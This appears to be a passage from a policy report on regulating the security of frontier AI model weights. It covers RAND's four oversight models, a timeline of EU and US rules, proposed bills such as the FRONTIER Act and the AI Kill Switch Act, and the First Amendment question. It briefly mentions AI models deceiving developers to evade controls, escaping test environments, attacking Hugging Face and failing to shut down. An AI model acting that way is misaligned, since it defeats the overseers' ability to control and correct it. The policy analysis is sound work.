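- clear security requirements;
- a way to verify that companies meet them;
- penalties, or benefits that a company can lose.

The evidence on verification is the most relevant to AI. Health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When they began auditing a sample, they found that many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found multifactor login missing and information poorly protected. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win a contract.

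Outside checks can fail too. Some of the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle payment cards missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. The health regulator lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had 60 to oversee more than a million organisations.

Judged by RAND's four elements, the EU has a regulator and serious penalties but weak verification. The American states have a more basic problem because they set no minimum requirement that anyone could verify.

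The study provides stronger evidence for outside checks than for any particular way of designing them. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on how well the regimes performed on security to say which approach protects best. Finding that companies broke the rules is also easier than showing that the rules stopped attackers. The study focused on American regimes, and the researchers spoke to relatively few current employees of AI companies.

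### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues turned these lessons into four models, which they rate as follows.

| Model | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
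| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The first regulatory model needs an act of Congress. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would become a regulator that approves security plans, inspects companies and can halt training until they fix critical problems. Government hackers would test the defences of the developers with the most powerful models. In the study's example, fines for the worst violations start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of revenue. A company with $10 billion in revenue would reach that cap after 38 days.

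Under the second approach, a developer would need an outside assessment before federal agencies could use its models. This could begin without a new statute, but it would reach only companies that want government business. The assessment would also have to cover the internal systems where developers build their models. Agencies can already use some leading models through approved cloud services, but the study notes that the developers need not apply the full set of controls to those internal systems.

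The third model relies on companies' reputations. A consortium would certify its members, arrange audits and publicly expel those that fail. Companies would know which measures are practical, but they could also agree on undemanding ones. The electricity industry tried voluntary standards for years, but some companies did not follow them fully, and in 2005 Congress made enforcement possible.

The fourth model would offer developers threat intelligence, staff vetting and simulated attacks by government experts, without requiring anything in return. Mitch and colleagues do not choose among the four, but argue that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous one expects the AI models to be and on whether the market already gives companies enough reason to protect them.

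### Cost, speed and scarce experts

The objection about cost is strongest for small companies. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told earlier researchers that federal security rules kept them out of defence work. For a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, an annual security test would cost little by comparison. But RAND's example of a government regime would require yearly audits for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations, and registration and baseline controls for models below that range. The lower figure is a hundredth of the EU's threshold, so many developers far from the frontier would have to pay for audits.

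Any government regime risks updating its rules too slowly. The Department of Homeland Security went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and its legal authority to enforce the chemical rules expired in 2023. A rule that specifies the kind of attacker a company must stop would stay current for longer than a list of required tools, but judging whether a company's defences are good enough takes more skill than checking them against a list.

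The shortage of experts is therefore the hardest objection to answer. Few people understand both frontier models and the methods of foreign intelligence services, and AI companies can pay them more than a regulator can. Delays also cause problems. When the federal programme for approving cloud services fell behind, some agencies used services that it had not approved.

The task is more manageable because there are few leading developers. The chairs who drafted the EU Code expected it to affect about 5 to 15 companies. A few dozen specialists could visit each of those every year, but could not also audit every developer above 10^23 operations. The study suggests borrowing testers from the National Security Agency and CISA, which already offer free services to defence contractors. Regulators could reserve these experts for the largest developers and use automated scans and random spot checks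 for the rest, as long as they don't treat a clean scan as proof of security.

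## Which rules are scheduled or proposed for the coming years?

Most of the binding rules due after 2026 come from laws that the European Union and three American states have already passed. Governments have also planned standards, tests and talks that will not be binding on their own.

| Date | What is due | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Yes |
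| 1 January 2027 | Illinois's Act takes effect, without its framework and audit duties | Yes |
| 1 January 2027 | California's technology department recommends whether to update SB 53's definitions | No |
| 12 January 2027 | Forecast publication of prEN 18282, the European standard for Article 15 | No |
| 22 January 2027 | Earliest end of South Korea's grace period on fines | Yes (the duties already apply) |
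| During 2027 | The EU's evaluation capacity opens | No |
| During 2027 | NIST hopes to finish its control overlays | No |
| During 2027 | Britain chairs the G20 and seeks a "Manchester Compact" | No |
| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models on the EU market before August 2025 must comply with the AI Act | Yes |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems | Yes |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act applies in full | Yes |
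| 1 January 2028 | Illinois requires frameworks and yearly audits | Yes |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk systems built into regulated products | Yes |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply | Yes |

A direct duty to protect weights will expand only in August 2027, when Article 55 starts to cover older models with systemic risk. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank AEI, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

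The United States has no binding federal rule scheduled. The proposals that might create one, and those from California, Europe and Britain, differ in what they would require.

| Proposal | Stage it would reach | Standard, access or disclosure? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Testing | Access | Introduced in September 2026 |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | All, through frameworks and reports | Disclosure, with outside verification | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
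| FRONTIER Act | All, through frameworks and reports | Disclosure, with outside assessment | Introduced in July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Production | A standard for shutdown, none for theft | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California's executive order | Not settled | None yet | Signed in September 2026 |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Development and production, through data centres | Possibly a standard for some cloud services | Proposed, not adopted |
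| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Disclosure and independent checks | To be negotiated in 2027 |

### Compulsory review before release

Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced the American AI Security Act in the House on 18 September 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency full access to their most powerful models before release. The agency would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. These checks would go beyond Executive Order 14409, which considers only hacking ability.

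The larger change under the bill that Mills describes is that developers could no longer decline to give the government access to their models. *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), issued by Rep. Gottheimer's office the day Trump signed the order, complained that the order's "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". Under the bill, the government would learn what a model can do, but developers would not have to secure the weights.

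Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead give the testing to the Energy Department. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make testing compulsory for any developer above a set computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senator Mark Warner's bill, which would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, defines a frontier model by its abilities, including any model that "could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks (U.S. Senate, 2026). That wording would cover a model that becomes dangerous only after someone retrains it, which computing thresholds can miss.

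The most powerful sponsors have not published a text. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, has been negotiating with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan says their draft would give developers a "duty of care" to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Those steps could well include guarding the model's weights, since someone who stole them could cause a catastrophe as easily as a customer could. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests.

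Compulsory testing can still be weak. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a plan under which the Commerce Department's testing centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the rule's strength would depend on whether the centre had enough staff to finish on time.

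### Outside assessors and reports of theft

The broadest federal proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House draft written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It is dated 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would create federal duties on transparency and incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, establish "independent verification organizations" and restrict state AI laws for three years.

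In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of that draft. Under the bill, licensed outside organisations would assess the "adequacy" of a very large developer's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

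Such an assessor, unlike an Illinois auditor, could find that a company's promises were too weak. That judgment would depend largely on what counts as adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft from Rep. Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the defined terms, so the sponsors intended to set some standard. But a definition of acceptable risk would not necessarily specify which attackers a company must be able to stop from stealing model weights.

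The FRONTIER Act also defines "AI-related development expenditures", presumably to help decide which developers are very large. If so, the bill could cover well-funded start-ups whose revenue is too low for the states' test.

The bill would close a gap in incident reporting too. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the Act, counts four triggers for a federal report within 72 hours. Three require no harm at all:

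- unauthorised access to model weights;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this;
- loss of control of a model.

Under the bill, a developer that discovered at noon on 1 March that an employee had copied an unreleased model would have to tell the federal government by noon on 4 March. The three state laws would not yet require a report. By the essay's interpretation, the bill would also require a report if a model broke out of its test environment, so it would cover testing as well as production.

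That breadth could flood the government with reports of minor incidents, and agreeing on definitions takes time. Congress passed a law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

Reporting and auditing would not make a test environment safer beforehand. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam therefore wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Containment rules would fill one of the clearest gaps in existing law.

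The override of state laws is the most disputed part of the June draft. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judges it "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. On weight security alone, replacing state laws with the federal framework looks better than that if Congress keeps the outside assessments and the duty to report theft, because the states' own clauses on weights require little. The objection is stronger for state rules on other subjects, which the draft would suspend without an obvious replacement.

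### Kill switches in Congress and California

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, according to the official U.S. House of Representatives record (*AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). The bill would require large developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown if a deployed model caused catastrophic harm. A company that defied the order could pay up to $20 million a day. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model above a computing threshold.

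This is a technical standard, although it concerns control rather than theft. The failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September shows why it might be useful, since an untested switch may not work. But the government could order a shutdown only after a deployed model had caused catastrophic harm, so this power would not have applied to that incident, which happened in training. A switch also would not work on stolen or downloaded copies.

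Moran had already introduced a separate AI Incident Reporting Act in late June, according to *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026). *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Rep. Gottheimer's office, 2026) describes another bill, meant to let companies and federal agencies see and stop unauthorised AI agents on their own networks.

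California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took up the same idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026. Mills reports that the order advances independent oversight of AI and directs officials to explore a kill switch. The recommendations were due by 16 November. A governor's order directs state agencies, so a new duty on private developers would normally need a statute. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so any such law would be left to the legislature and the next governor.

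### Proposals for a minimum level of protection

Almost none of these bills would specify how secure a model's weights must be. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of June 2025 comes closer, as it would direct the National Security Agency to write an "AI Security Playbook" that identifies weaknesses in AI technology and ways to respond to cyber threats. The playbook would only be advisory. A January 2026 copy of AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) lists the bill as not enacted.

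*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal from November, proposes that federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with the safeguards required at each level. The scale would be modeled on how the government already grades nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies, as federal supervisors do at large banks.

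A scale of this kind could set a minimum level of security that rises with a model's abilities, which the EU Code and the state laws lack. It might, for example, require SL3 protection for one class of model and SL4 for the next. The proposal leaves those decisions to the agencies and gives them six months, which is very little time given that RAND's experts could not agree on the higher levels.

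### Europe and Britain

The Cloud and AI Development Act is mainly meant to expand data-centre capacity. The European Commission announced it in the AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, aiming to at least triple the EU's capacity within five to seven years. The Commission also wanted certain highly critical services to run on secure cloud capacity based in Europe. Security conditions for such clouds could apply to the operators that host models, which the AI Act does not regulate directly. These conditions would protect a model's weights only if the model ran on one of those clouds. The European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text before the Act becomes binding.

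Britain is starting with a diplomatic proposal, the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Theft of model weights is not one of these headings, though a stolen model would clearly be an incident worth disclosing.

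Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British AI bill. The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement on them because its members include the United States, China and the EU. But its declarations are political promises, so a government that broke one would face no legal penalty.

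### Could Washington require a review under existing law?

The case for existing authority rests on export-control law, which the Commerce Department used to restrict Anthropic's models in June, and the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used to demand information from developers in 2023. An administration could use both, first requiring developers to describe a model and then threatening to restrict foreign access to it if the answers were alarming.

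Neither law clearly lets the government make a company submit a model for testing before selling it to Americans. In 2024, members of Congress also seemed to doubt the government's powers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill* presented a bill to give the Commerce Department authority to use export controls on AI systems. A Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created a review office in the same department, cited testimony that the government might lack authority over the risks of frontier models.

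An unpassed bill that would grant a power is weak evidence that the government lacks it, because legislators often propose such bills to remove doubt. The existing statutes are better evidence, because they deal with exports and industrial information. A new statute such as the American AI Security Act would settle the question of authority, leaving only constitutional questions.

### Are weights protected speech?

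The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that limit speech, and courts are especially hostile to laws that require official permission before publication. Developers of open-weight models could argue that publishing weights is speech, since other researchers study and learn from them. They could cite two federal appeals court rulings. *Junger v. Daley* (2000) held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) struck down export licensing for encryption code, but the court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case.

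The government would answer that nobody reads a model's billions of weights the way people read source code, and that the weights matter for what they do when a computer runs them. Even if a court accepted that weights are speech, the government could rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court treated code as speech but reasoned that the ban targeted the program's function. Under that reasoning, a rule can survive if it serves a substantial public interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

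No court appears to have decided the question for weights. A law's design could matter as much as the answer. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt access to a judge. The Senate draft comes closer to that standard because it includes a right to go to court, whereas the June order provides no appeal.

The speech argument is strongest against a rule that stops a developer from publishing weights. It is weaker against tests of a model whose weights the developer plans to keep secret, though the developer might claim that the model's answers are also speech. It has almost no force against a duty to protect weights from theft, because that duty does not stop anyone from publishing what they want.

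### What is likely to pass

Dates set in law are more certain than proposed ones, but they can still change. In July 2026, the EU postponed Article 15 for stand-alone systems six days before it was due to apply.

Support in Congress grew after the summer's incidents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) was more pessimistic the same day, because members had not reached a consensus and Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the November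 election.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
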